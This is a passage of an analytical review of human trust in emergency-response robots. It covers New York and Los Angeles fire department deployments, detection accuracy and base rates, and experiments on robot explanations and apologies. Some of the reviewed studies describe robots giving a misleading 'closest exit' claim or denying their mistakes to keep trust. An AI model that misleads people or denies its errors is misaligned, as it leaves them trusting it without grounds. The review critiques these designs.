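In 2022, the department bought two Spot robots, four-legged machines made by Boston Dynamics. One went to its first emergency in April 2023, when a parking garage collapsed in Lower Manhattan. Captain Michael Leo of the robotics unit told Petrillo, in *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*, that after a second collapse commanders did not want to send in firefighters or search dogs, so the robot was the best option left. He added that robots usually struggle with rubble, but this one could mostly avoid it by keeping to ramps and open spaces.

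The City of New York (2023) described the result more confidently. In a statement at an event to promote police and fire technology, it credited the robot's thermal camera with helping teams determine that nobody else was trapped. That is hard to reconcile with the other account, because a robot that keeps to open spaces can show that nobody is lying in the open but provides much less information about people under the concrete.

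The difference can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose commanders think there is a 10% chance that someone is still inside, and that the robot would find that person with probability *d*. If it finds nobody, the chance that someone is there after all is:

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

A robot might have a 90% chance of detecting a person in the open, so a search that finds nobody would lower the chance that someone is there from 10% to 1.1%. It might have only a 10% chance of detecting a person under rubble, so the same result would lower the chance only to 9.1%. Commanders may have had other reasons to think that the garage was empty, such as a list of the people who worked there. If they relied on the robot alone, they had only weak evidence that it was empty.

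The department's later examples are tasks better suited to its robots. At a conference in March 2026, Leo described a leak in a steam main near Grand Central. McNabb (2026), in *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations*, reports that drones and a four-legged robot took temperature and other readings close to the pipe and located the source, so repair crews could order the right parts. The crews would have discovered any error when they opened the street. In the Bronx, after a chimney collapsed down the side of a building, drones filmed the damage so firefighters didn't have to stand beneath it.

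The ground robots are still rarely used in these ways. WABC's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* (2026) reported in February that the garage was the only emergency they had been sent to. The steam leak either happened after that report or WABC did not count it as an emergency, so the total is at most two in about four years. A commander in New York is therefore unlikely to have worked with one before, and has to rely on the robotics team for most of what they know about it.

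The team is organised with this in mind. One person controls the robot, an assistant monitors safety, and a data specialist handles the video and readings. An officer leads them, interprets the data and reports to the incident commander. The commander gets a firefighter's judgement of the robot's pictures, from someone who uses the same terms and can answer questions. This arrangement should catch some errors of the Dekle Beach kind, if the officer knows when a sensor is unreliable. It also adds a step at which uncertainty can be lost, for example if the officer reports "we saw nobody on the ramps" as "nobody is inside".

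Training now focuses on disaster conditions as well as how to operate the robots. In April 2025, the department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, held three days of training for other agencies. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *FDNY and NIST host 'Train the Trainer' event* (2025) describes practical sessions with drones and ground robots. Carlo (2025), in *FDNY training other agencies how to respond to emergencies with drones, robots*, notes that flying a drone at a building collapse or a high-rise fire is much harder than simply flying one. Leo's article, Firehouse's *Fire Departments Considering a Robotics Program Benefit from Lessons Learned by FDNY* (2026), describes the 14 years it took the department to reach this point.

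### Los Angeles: a robot that carries a hose

The Los Angeles Fire Department gives its best-known robot, the Thermite RS3, a simpler job. The tracked vehicle weighs 3,500 pounds (about 1,600 kilograms) and has a plough on the front and a nozzle that can pump 2,500 gallons of water a minute. The department used it at a fire on the robot's first day in service (LAFD, 2020) and assigned it to 39 fires over roughly the next three years, or about one a month.

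Most were fires in commercial buildings that crews had decided to fight defensively, which generally means from outside, because the building was too dangerous to enter. Captain Richard Diede, who runs the unit, says in Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026) that the technology is most valuable for keeping crews out of places they might not survive while still putting water on the fire. The robot has a thermal camera and can also look for victims, but that is a secondary use.

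Responders can trust a firefighting robot without knowing much about how it works. If it stalls or misses, the operator can see that the water isn't reaching the fire, and the crew can use the hoses they would have used without it. The loss from a failure, L in the risk formula, is mostly time and an expensive vehicle. When a search robot misses someone, the operator sees no such sign of failure. This difference may help explain why the Los Angeles robot went to 39 fires while New York's robot dogs had hardly left the station, although the two departments also bought different machines for different emergencies.

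People control the robot at every stage. The incident commander decides whether to use it. The City of Los Angeles (2020) planned to house it with firefighters who already held search-and-rescue certificates. According to Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous*, an operator drives it from up to 900 feet (about 270 metres) away, using pictures from four cameras. Either the commander or the operator can stop it. Because the robot doesn't plan its own actions, most disagreements will be between those two people.

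### Murphy's Law of Autonomy

Murphy's Law of Autonomy, named after Robin Murphy, is the claim that robots in real use have less autonomy than their designers planned. People then have to do the work meant for software, often without the screens, staff or procedures to do it well.

A year before the World Trade Center attack, researchers demonstrated software at a fire training academy that could flag possible victims by skin colour, heat, colour change and movement. It ran on the Urban, an early version of the Packbot that could also tell when it had flipped over and right itself. None of this was available in New York. The software could not readily be moved to the Packbot, which the search teams had turned down anyway. Murphy's team had a computer interface for its small crawlers, but it had broken. Tired people watched the screens without software to help them and missed a head and a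 hand. The software might have missed them too, since fire had badly burned the remains and the hot rubble would have masked any body heat.

Later cases fit the same pattern. The hurricane model labelled buildings by itself, but specialists had to prepare its input and check its output. Petrillo calls Spot fully autonomous, but Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022) reports that New York's firefighters would control their two robots remotely.

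The reasons differ, though, and not all are failures. In 2001, the software was missing or broken. In New York, the department chose to keep a person in control of a robot that could have done more on its own. Murphy argued in 2004 that full autonomy was undesirable in the near term, partly because rescue workers did not trust it and would not accept robots that had it. The makers of most of the robots on the pile had also designed them for a person to steer through pipes and ducts. A few such cases can illustrate the law, but testing it would require comparing planned and actual autonomy across many deployments.

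The law matters for trust because responders often form their first opinion of a robot at a demonstration. Suppose a commander watches a robot find nine out of ten hidden volunteers by itself in a training building. At the next collapse, the victim-detection software is not available, and an operator searching by video finds only half of the people there. With the same 10% starting chance as in the garage example, a search that finds nobody leaves a 5.3% chance that someone is inside. A commander who still assumes the demonstration's detection rate will put it at 1.1%. In Lee and See's terms, this trust lacks specificity, because the commander has applied trust earned with the detection software to a search done without it.

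A demonstration can also make people trust a robot too little. A robot that hits a wall while driving itself may work well under an experienced operator, but anyone who saw only the collision will not ask for it. The Packbot's unfinished look may have had this effect on the search teams in 2001.

The Los Angeles Fire Department's experience shows how a first impression of a robot can give way to a better-informed opinion. Its chief became interested in robots after seeing a news report about Colossus, a French machine that fought the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame after the crews had to leave. iNFOnews' *LA's newest firefighter, a robot, can go where humans can't* describes how he then introduced the RS3 to onlookers in a large parking lot. Neither event gave much evidence of how often a robot fails at a warehouse fire. After 39 fires, the department could judge the RS3 by its own record with the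 same machine, the same remote control and operators its commanders knew.

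## How reliable must a robot be before responders depend on it?

No single accuracy figure determines whether responders will depend on a robot. In a 2025 survey, responders wanted a robot's labels to be right about 75% of the time, on average, before they would trust them. A person detector that met this standard could still miss one survivor in four and raise 13 false alarms for every survivor it found. Other studies suggest that trust also depends on how urgent the task is and whether the robot answers when someone calls it. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questionnaires and simulations rather than real incidents.

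### The accuracy responders ask for

Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 working responders from eight countries, including firefighters, medics and on-site commanders. The questionnaire asked about labels that a robot adds to its raw sensor data, such as what an object is, how far away it is and what danger it poses. On average, responders said the labels would have to be 74.6% accurate for them to trust the labels and 67.8% accurate for them to find the labels useful.

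It makes sense that the second figure is lower, because responders can still use a label that is too unreliable to act on to decide where to look first.

Most people required at least as much accuracy for trust as for usefulness, but a few required less, and some treated the two as the same thing. Two of the 22 gave no number. One would accept any accuracy as long as responders knew what it was. The other thought the figure depended on the situation, but that a sensor should do better than a human.

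Ruan and colleagues chart the individual answers without giving a range or standard deviation. The averages don't support their conclusion that participants will trust labels that are more than 75% accurate. If ten responders wanted 60% accuracy and ten wanted 90%, the average would be 75%, but labels that were 75% accurate would satisfy only the first ten. The researchers also recruited participants through professional contacts, and all but one felt more positive than negative about robots. Responders who dislike robots might have set higher figures.

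Both averages are close to a threshold from research on other kinds of automation. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), Wickens and Dixon found that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability is below 70–75%. On that evidence, labels that were 67.8% accurate could be worse than no labels. But the threshold must depend on how well people do alone, since a firefighter who can see nothing through the smoke has less to lose from a poor label than one with a clear view.

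People may also misjudge whether a robot meets their own standard. The same paper reports that they often underestimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, perhaps because they expect machines to be flawless. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) similarly reports that people depend more on a more reliable aid, but by less than its reliability justifies. The volunteers in the drone warfare simulation made the opposite mistake when they adopted a robot's random answers.

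### What 75% accuracy means in a search

The survey questions did not specify a task or a type of error, but how reliable a robot must be depends heavily on both. In this invented example, a drone finds 200 heat sources after an earthquake. Five are people, and the rest are animals, engines and warm debris. A detector has a 75% chance of classifying each source correctly, whether or not it is a person. The table shows the average result over many such searches.

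| | Detector reports a person | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Not people | 48.75 | 146.25 | 195 |
| Total | 52.5 | 147.5 | 200 |

The detector gives about four true alarms and 49 false ones, so an alarm is right only 7% of the time (3.75 out of 52.5). Most alarms are false because there are 39 times as many non-people as people, even though the detector wrongly flags only a quarter of the non-people.

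The detector is still useful. A rescue team checking sources at random would have to visit 40 for each person they found, but going only to the alarms reduces that to 14. A responder who expected "75% accurate" to mean that three in four alarms were real would give up on the detector long before the fourteenth visit.

Two detectors with the same overall accuracy can also be very different to work with. A detector that scores 75% on these 200 sources is right about 150 of them. One such detector could find all five people and raise 50 false alarms, while another could miss all five and raise 45.

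*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes an experiment with similar proportions. Over 100 trials, an automated threat detector correctly reported eight threats, missed two, raised 36 false alarms and correctly gave the all-clear 54 times. It was 62% reliable overall, but its alarms were right 18% of the time and its all-clears 96% of the time.

Real searches can be harder than the illustration. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) cites a police search over forest in which fewer than 3.5% of one type of detector's reports on colour images were correct. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes running two versions of a detector on 18,759 frames from a search for a missing hiker in Japan. The first version flagged 1,522 frames, and the second, which had more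 training, flagged 1,377. Reviewers checked all of these by eye and passed four images to the search team. On a standard set of test images, 78.6% of the second version's reports were correct.

The test images were much more crowded than the search area. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) reports 337 people in the 101 images of that test set, more than three per image. A real search for one person may produce thousands of images, so even if the detector made errors at the same rate, a much larger share of its alarms would be false.

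Some false alarms can still help a search team. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that look for whatever the user names in words. When three of the models were asked to find only people, between 63% and 79% of their false reports of a person overlapped with someone's belongings. An accuracy score counts a backpack labelled as a person as an error, but a search team would want to know about the backpack.

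### Trusting an alarm and trusting silence

An operator needs to decide separately how far to trust a detector's alarms and how far to trust its silence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses Meyer's terms "compliance" for how people respond to an alarm and "reliance" for how they respond when the system stays silent. The two are partly independent because different factors affect them. (Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, for any dependence on a machine.)

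In the illustration, an alarm raises the chance that a heat source is a person from 2.5% to 7.1%, and silence lowers it to 0.8%. A team with calibrated trust would expect most alarms to be false but check them all first, then check the silent sources if it had time. At five minutes per check, the alarms would take a little under four and a half hours and all 200 sources almost 17. If the team checks only the alarms, and the detector's errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that it will miss at least one of the five people.

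As the team checked alarms, they would find 13 false ones for every correct one, but they wouldn't discover the survivors who were missed unless they also checked sources that hadn't triggered an alarm. They could easily lose trust in the alarms, which are worth checking, while still trusting that no alarm means no survivor, even though a quarter of survivors don't trigger one.

Studies of other detection systems have often found that false alarms damage trust more than misses do. However, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of those studies used difficult detection tasks. One study found that false alarms and misses affected trust about equally when both were easy to see. Emergency workers in Florida, who could easily check the road-damage model's reports, tolerated false alarms much better than misses.

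How much responders can infer from a robot detecting nobody also depends on the conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, two high-school researchers, tested three detectors on aerial colour images. In clear daylight, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. When the researchers darkened the images to about 1/22 of the original light, equivalent to a dim dusk, all three found nobody. On 300 night images taken by drones over cities, one of the detectors found two of 759 people. Part of that failure may be due to the unfamiliar urban scenes rather than the darkness.

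The operator can't tell that this has happened, because a picture in which the detector cannot detect anyone looks the same as one with nobody in it. If the detector in the illustration failed in this way, each silent source would still have a 2.5% chance of being a person, the same as if nobody had searched. Yet the detector would correctly classify all 195 non-people, raising its overall accuracy from 75% to 97.5%. A thermal camera doesn't need daylight, but a detector that uses one can fail silently for other reasons.

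Clothing also affects detection. Venkat and Anjali filmed a motionless person on the ground in ordinary, earth-coloured clothes from heights of 60 to 117 metres. The better of their two detectors ranked the person among its 16 most likely candidates in at most 7.5% of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, the detector did so in up to 100% of samples at 90 metres. The tests were small, with one person at one site, but they suggest a commander should ask what the missing person was wearing before treating an area as clear.

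The number of false alarms can also change from place to place. A detector scores each candidate and reports those above a threshold, which its developers set to keep false alarms at an acceptable rate. When Venkat and Anjali set a standard detector's threshold at one location and used it at others, the detector raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended. Doubling the false alarms in the illustration would reduce the share of alarms that are true from 7% to under 4%. A responder who had learned how far to trust the detector at one site would then trust its alarms too much at the next.

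### Ambulances that drive themselves

Responders do seem to adjust their trust when asked about specific conditions. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reports a survey of 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. The staff imagined working on board a self-driving ambulance that did not need them to touch the wheel or pedals. They rated it on seven-point scales, first for ordinary driving and then for driving to an emergency.

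The 34 participants trusted the automated ambulance less for emergency driving than for ordinary driving. They were also less willing to ride in it, felt more anxious and thought it would do less to improve safety. In their comments, they mentioned the unpredictable behaviour of other road users and the need for human judgement. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting automation to be less reliable on an emergency run, so the lower trust shows some of what Lee and See call specificity. Nobody can say whether that trust was calibrated, because the ambulance was hypothetical and had no record. Only one participant had ever used a highly automated driving service. Everyone also answered about ordinary driving first, which may have encouraged them to answer differently about emergencies.

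When asked who would be most responsible for a crash, 30 of the 34 participants (88%) named the same party in both conditions.

| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| The crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| The driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The fire department | 5 | 6 |

On average, the 18 people who blamed the crew both times assigned it about 85% of the responsibility, although the crew in the scenario did not have to drive. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi relate this to Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which people blame a human operator for the failure of a machine that the operator barely controlled.

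Blame can affect how reliable a machine must be before responders will depend on it. In the risk formula, the loss from a failure, L, would include the consequences for the crew's careers and consciences as well as the harm to the patient. Crew members who expect to be blamed if an automated system crashes may prefer to drive themselves, even if the system is somewhat safer. One participant would not use automated driving if the driver could be blamed for its crashes. The survey gave no details of the crash, including whether the crew could have prevented it, so the same people might assign blame differently after a real one.

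### Two robots and a three-minute silence

At a large disaster, responders may have to work with a robot they have never seen. They depend on swift trust, the provisional trust that people form at once in a team that has not worked together. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) tested how well such trust survives a failure. In December 2023, they recruited 22 people at a former department store in Bristol. Twenty were members of the public, one was a police officer and one was a firefighter who had been an incident commander.

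Each participant played a firefighter checking a burnt building for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots, one with a red flag and one with a blue flag. The participant scanned ten codes that stood for gas valves. For five of them, the participant also had to call a robot from a tablet. Hidden experimenters controlled the robots, which seemed to drive themselves.

For half the participants, the robots stopped answering calls after three minutes. The tablet warned of a possible communications problem, then showed "Robot is unavailable" whenever the participant called a robot. The robots kept driving around the room. Three minutes later, the tablet reported that communications were back, and the robots answered again.

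*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) reports trust scores from questionnaires given before and after the task. People who had experienced the outage finished with an average of 60.5 out of 100, compared with 81.1 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the outage group had started at 73.3, and with so few people, its fall of about 13 points could be due to chance. Part of the final gap came from a rise in trust among people whose robots had worked properly.

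Interviews suggest that the robots' unexplained refusals caused much of the loss of trust. Some participants thought the robots were busy with something more important, while others called them rude or selfish. One first assumed there was a signal fault, but began to doubt the robots' integrity after three or four failed calls. Another said of the outage, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Seeing that the robots were working but still wouldn't come probably made participants trust them even less.

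Some trust returned when the robots began to answer again. One person went back to only "half trust" after learning that the robots could cut out for a long time, which was a sensible response. Others said they were willing to rely on the robots but would not call this trust. Most thought that good communication or an explanation could repair trust. However, the researchers gave no questionnaire during the outage or when it ended, so the evidence for a recovery comes only from what people said afterwards.

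The outages changed what participants did less than what they said. The outage group completed about 4.4 joint tasks on average, not significantly fewer than the other group's 4.9. Only a robot could complete these tasks, and each was worth five points instead of one, so participants had good reason to call the robots again whatever they thought of them. The main drawback was the extra effort. The outage group sent about 35 messages to the robots instead of 12, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish instead of 6 minutes 15 seconds.

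### Why people called the nearest robot

The two robots were the same model, but participants did more joint tasks with the blue one. The demonstration before the task had led most people to start anticlockwise, and the blue robot happened to go the same way. In interviews, 14 of the 22 said they chose a robot mainly because it was near them. Some also described the blue robot as part of the team, or as more dependable, because it had stayed with them.

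Calling the nearest robot makes sense because it saves time, but its position had nothing to do with its reliability, so being nearest was no reason to trust it more. One participant also believed that the blue robot moved at almost half the speed of the red one, although their actual speeds were about the same. At a real incident, a responder could likewise come to prefer a worse robot because it happened to start beside them.

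Participants were particularly annoyed when a robot standing next to them was "unavailable" and they had to wait for the other one to come to them.

Webb and colleagues also tracked how people and robots moved when within two metres of each other. In the outage group, people whose walking speed became less coordinated with the blue robot's tended to lose more trust (a correlation of −0.65). The researchers hope a robot could use such changes as an early warning that a teammate is losing trust in it. The finding is fragile because it comes from about ten people and was the only one of four such correlations to reach significance (p = 0.04). If there were no real relationship and the four tests were independent, at least one would look this strong about 15% of the time. People may also have moved differently because the outage interrupted their routine, whether or not they trusted the robots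 less.

Only two of the 22 participants were professionals, so the experiment cannot show whether responders would react as the public did. A firefighter who is used to losing radio contact might forgive a silent robot more easily, or might refuse to work with one that had already failed.

### When a high trust score counts as success

Developers often treat a high trust rating as good news. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) had seven adults monitor a simulated drone on a triage mission, which involves sorting casualties by how urgently they need care. The participants did the task with the standard screens and with an AI assistant that also interpreted the mission and suggested what to do. They had about five minutes of training and five minutes on the task. The researchers do not describe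 any of them as responders.

On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants gave an average rating of 4.64 when asked whether the assistant's support felt reliable and its behaviour was predictable. Their average rating for mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 on a five-point scale when they worked with the assistant. Saha and colleagues advise caution because the sample was small, but they present the high trust as a sign that the assistant provided dependable support.

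The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the study did not compare the ratings with how often the assistant was right. A score of 4.64 may have been deserved if the assistant made no mistakes, but it would be a sign of overtrust if the assistant missed a casualty and nobody noticed. Seven people who had used it for a few minutes could tell whether it was clear and pleasant to work with, but had little chance to learn how often it failed. The lower workload is also ambiguous, because people find a task easier both when a machine helps them and when they stop checking its answers.

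A better test would give the assistant a known rate of misses and false alarms, and make some of its errors hard to spot. Researchers could then count how often responders acted on a false alarm, and how often they looked again when the assistant reported finding nobody. None of these studies of responders and robot teams ran such a test. The surveys in eight countries and in Himeji covered machines that the participants had not tried, and the Bristol experiment varied whether the robots answered but not the accuracy of their answers.

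## Do explanations and apologies make trust more accurate?

Explanations and apologies often make people trust a robot more, but researchers have rarely tested whether they make that trust more accurate. They do so only if they make people more likely to follow a robot that is right than one that is wrong. Most experiments kept the robot's reliability fixed and counted any rise in trust as a success. All the experiments used volunteers, nearly always in simulations, and none tested disaster victims or emergency responders.

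### A robot that gives a reason

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020), Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested whether a short explanation could persuade people to follow a robot that had already made a mistake. They recruited 240 people online and repeated the part of the earlier crowd study in which a robot took a detour, then directed people away from the exit that a crowd was running to.

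The robot also displayed a message asking the person to follow it. One version gave no reason, and each of the others gave a different one. The table includes a group from the earlier study that saw no message.

| Message | People who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None (earlier study) | 7 of 59 (12%) |
| Request with no reason | 13 of 59 (22%) |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 (32%) |
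| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 (44%) |

With no message from the robot, 78% of people followed the crowd. When the robot said it knew the closest exit, almost as many people followed it as followed the crowd.

Only three of the ten comparisons between these groups were statistically significant. The "emergency robot" and "closest exit" messages both did better than no message, and "closest exit" did better than the bare request. Under a stricter threshold that accounts for making ten comparisons, only the difference between "closest exit" and no message would remain significant. The researchers recruited those two groups for different studies, which weakens the comparison.

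A second experiment, with 116 people, compared the "closest exit" message with a much longer one. In the long version, the robot said it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one. The long message did not lead more people to follow the robot (39%, compared with 42% for the short message), and people took 7.5 seconds longer to get out. People in the earlier crowd study had only 40 seconds to get out.

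Relying only on people's own accounts would have exaggerated the robot's influence. In the first experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 31% of those who saw a message ended up in the corridor it directed them to. Some may have started to follow the robot and then changed their minds.

### Why more followers can mean worse decisions

The most persuasive message was misleading, because the two exits were equally far away. People could not see either exit, so they could not check the message, and the robot could have displayed the same words while pointing to a dead end.

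A simple model shows what such a message does. Suppose exactly one of the two directions is safe, and the robot points to it with probability *p*. If a share *f* of people follow the robot whether or not it is right, the share who go the safe way is:

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Raising *f* from 12% to 44%, as the "closest exit" message did, changes the share of people who go the safe way by 0.32 × (2p − 1). The share rises from 20% to 45% if the robot is right 90% of the time, but falls from 65% to 52% if it is right only 30% of the time. The message therefore helps people only when the robot is usually right, and it does not help them judge whether that is the case.

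A message that improved calibration would have different effects when the robot is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the robot is right half the time, and 44% of people follow it in either case. Then 50% of people go the safe way. If a message raised the share who follow to 64% when the robot is right and lowered it to 24% when it is wrong, 44% would still follow on average, but 70% would go the safe way. To find such a message, researchers would have to vary both whether the robot is right and what it says.

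### Do empty reasons work?

The explanation "Because I am a robot" gives an evacuee no new information. Nayyar and colleagues based it on an experiment reported by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Experimenters approached 120 people at a university copier and asked to use it first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

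| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

The empty reason worked as well as a real one for small favours but had no effect on large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content, but consider the content when agreeing would take effort. If so, an empty reason should not persuade someone to run away from a crowd to save their life. The robot experiment fits this prediction, since adding "because I am a robot" to the request gained only two followers.

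Nayyar and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract of their 2020 paper that explanations make people more likely to follow a robot, even when the explanations are uninformative, but they acknowledge in the conclusion that this result was not statistically significant. They also predict that empty reasons may have more influence in a real evacuation, when people are under stress. That is possible, but the copier experiment suggests the opposite, because the empty reason stopped working when more was at stake.

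The copier result is also weaker than its fame suggests. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) combined the small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%. This 12.5-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The striking result for small favours comes from groups of only 15 or 16 people.

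Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran similar experiments at copying machines and did not replicate the result. People agreed less often when someone said they did not want to wait than when someone said they felt sick, so they evidently paid attention to the reason. Folkes used different wording from the original, so this was only a partial replication. Gelman reports that Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This claim is much weaker than the popular one that any reason will do.

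### When an apology works

Apologies and promises can also persuade people to follow a robot again after it has failed. In 2015, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested both on 319 online volunteers in the virtual office, in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*. In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had earlier led them straight to the meeting room, but only 24% did if it had taken a detour and said nothing about it.

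For other volunteers, the robot took the detour and then displayed a message, either as soon as they reached the meeting room or when it offered to guide them out. The table compares each message with a detour followed by no message.

| Message | Straight after the detour | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for taking so long | No significant effect | More people followed |
| Promise to be a better guide | No significant effect | More people followed |
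| "This exit is closer" | Not tested | More people followed |
| Empty speech bubble | Not tested | No significant effect |

After the three messages that worked, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no mistake. The empty speech bubble did not have this effect, so the messages probably did more than attract attention.

The evidence that timing matters is firmer for promises than for apologies. The late promise did significantly better than the early one, but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance. The wording of the promise also changed with the timing, from a better guide "next time" in the early promise to "this time" in the late one. Robinette and colleagues suggest that people may discount a promise about a next time that might never come.

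Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the experiment and found an even larger gap: 23% followed the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. They then changed one feature at a time to find out why:

- When the late message disappeared after five seconds, 68% followed the robot. When it disappeared after three seconds, 53% did.
- When a shorter survey reduced the time between the mistake and the emergency, 33% followed after an early message and 58% after a late one. Neither figure differed significantly from the original.
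- When the researchers simply asked people to leave the building, without an emergency, 42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one, which was not a significant difference.

The results exclude people who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, who made up 29% of otherwise valid participants in 2015 and 45% in 2018. This may have exaggerated the benefit of a late message. In the basic 2018 version, the message stayed visible for as long as the robot was in view, so people who followed the robot had longer to read it and were probably more likely to remember it, and so to be counted. The five-second message reduced this problem and worked almost as well, so the bias probably does not explain the whole effect. In a real evacuation, though, a robot would also have to guide the people who missed its message.

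### Repairing trust in a robot that is still faulty

Before the apology, people in the virtual office distinguished sharply between a robot with a good record and one with a bad record. A well-timed apology or promise removed most of that difference, although it gave no evidence that the robot had become a better guide. The robot did lead people to a real exit, so the message may have corrected undertrust, but it would probably have been just as persuasive if the robot had still been lost.

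An apology is evidence that a robot has improved only if repaired robots are more likely to apologise than faulty ones. In the invented example from earlier, a working robot is right 90% of the time, a broken one is right 50% of the time, and the evacuee alone is right 80% of the time. Suppose the evacuee thinks, after a failure, that there is a 30% chance the robot is working again. The evacuee should then expect it to be right 62% of the time, which is less than 80%, and so should not follow it. If robots apologise after every failure, an apology should not change the 30% estimate.

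Now suppose the robot can test itself. It reports that it is working again in 90% of cases where this is true and in 10% of cases where it is false. After such a report, the chance that it is working is:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

The robot should now be right about 82% of the time, so following it is slightly better than going alone. The evacuee has good reason to trust the report because the robot would usually not have given it if the fault had remained.

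In an experiment on simulated hospital deliveries, by contrast, a robot's messages changed people's trust while its reliability stayed the same. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, analysed data from 16 online volunteers who chose, in each of 60 rounds, whether to let the robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it worked alone. The researchers fitted a model in which a person's trust is either high or low, and estimated how trust changed after a failure.

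| Robot's message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denied making a mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial best preserved high trust, and long explanations best restored it. The long explanations included a claim that staff had fixed the fault or were fixing it, yet the success rate stayed at 75%. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial when the robot is to blame.

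The scoring rules suggest that this high trust was overtrust. Volunteers gained 50 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 if it failed, and gained 30 if they steered it themselves. At a 75% success rate, letting the robot work alone was worth an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half the value of steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match steering. Yet when trust was high, volunteers let it work alone in at least 91% of rounds. They may have thought avoiding the effort of steering was worth the lost points. The estimates are also uncertain because the sample was small. The experiment also had no condition in which the robot failed and said nothing.

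Apologies may restore goodwill more than confidence in a robot's ability. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a real four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed to deliver building blocks, average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100. After it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In the other task, counting bricks, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

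Ratings of the robot's warmth recovered more than ratings of its competence, so the students did not simply forget the failure. Because every student received the apology, some of the recovery may have come from the passage of time. Among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust in the delivery task fell further after the apology.

People can discover that a promise was empty if the robot fails again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which trust fell further after a broken promise than when the robot had not responded to its first failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) also reports that apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate. This helps protect people who work with a robot for weeks from trusting empty promises, but an evacuee may not have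 time to see a second failure.

Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 volunteers solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. The volunteers rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, even if it said only that something might have gone wrong. A robot that can detect its own failures deserves more trust than one that cannot, but the researchers had scripted both the failures and the acknowledgements. When the robot named the exact fault, it usually also corrected the mistake, so the volunteers may have been responding partly to the correction.

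In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) found that compensation restored trust better than apology, denial, explanation or silence in an online task. But a guide robot has little to offer as compensation to someone it has led into smoke.

### When a robot refuses or changes the plan

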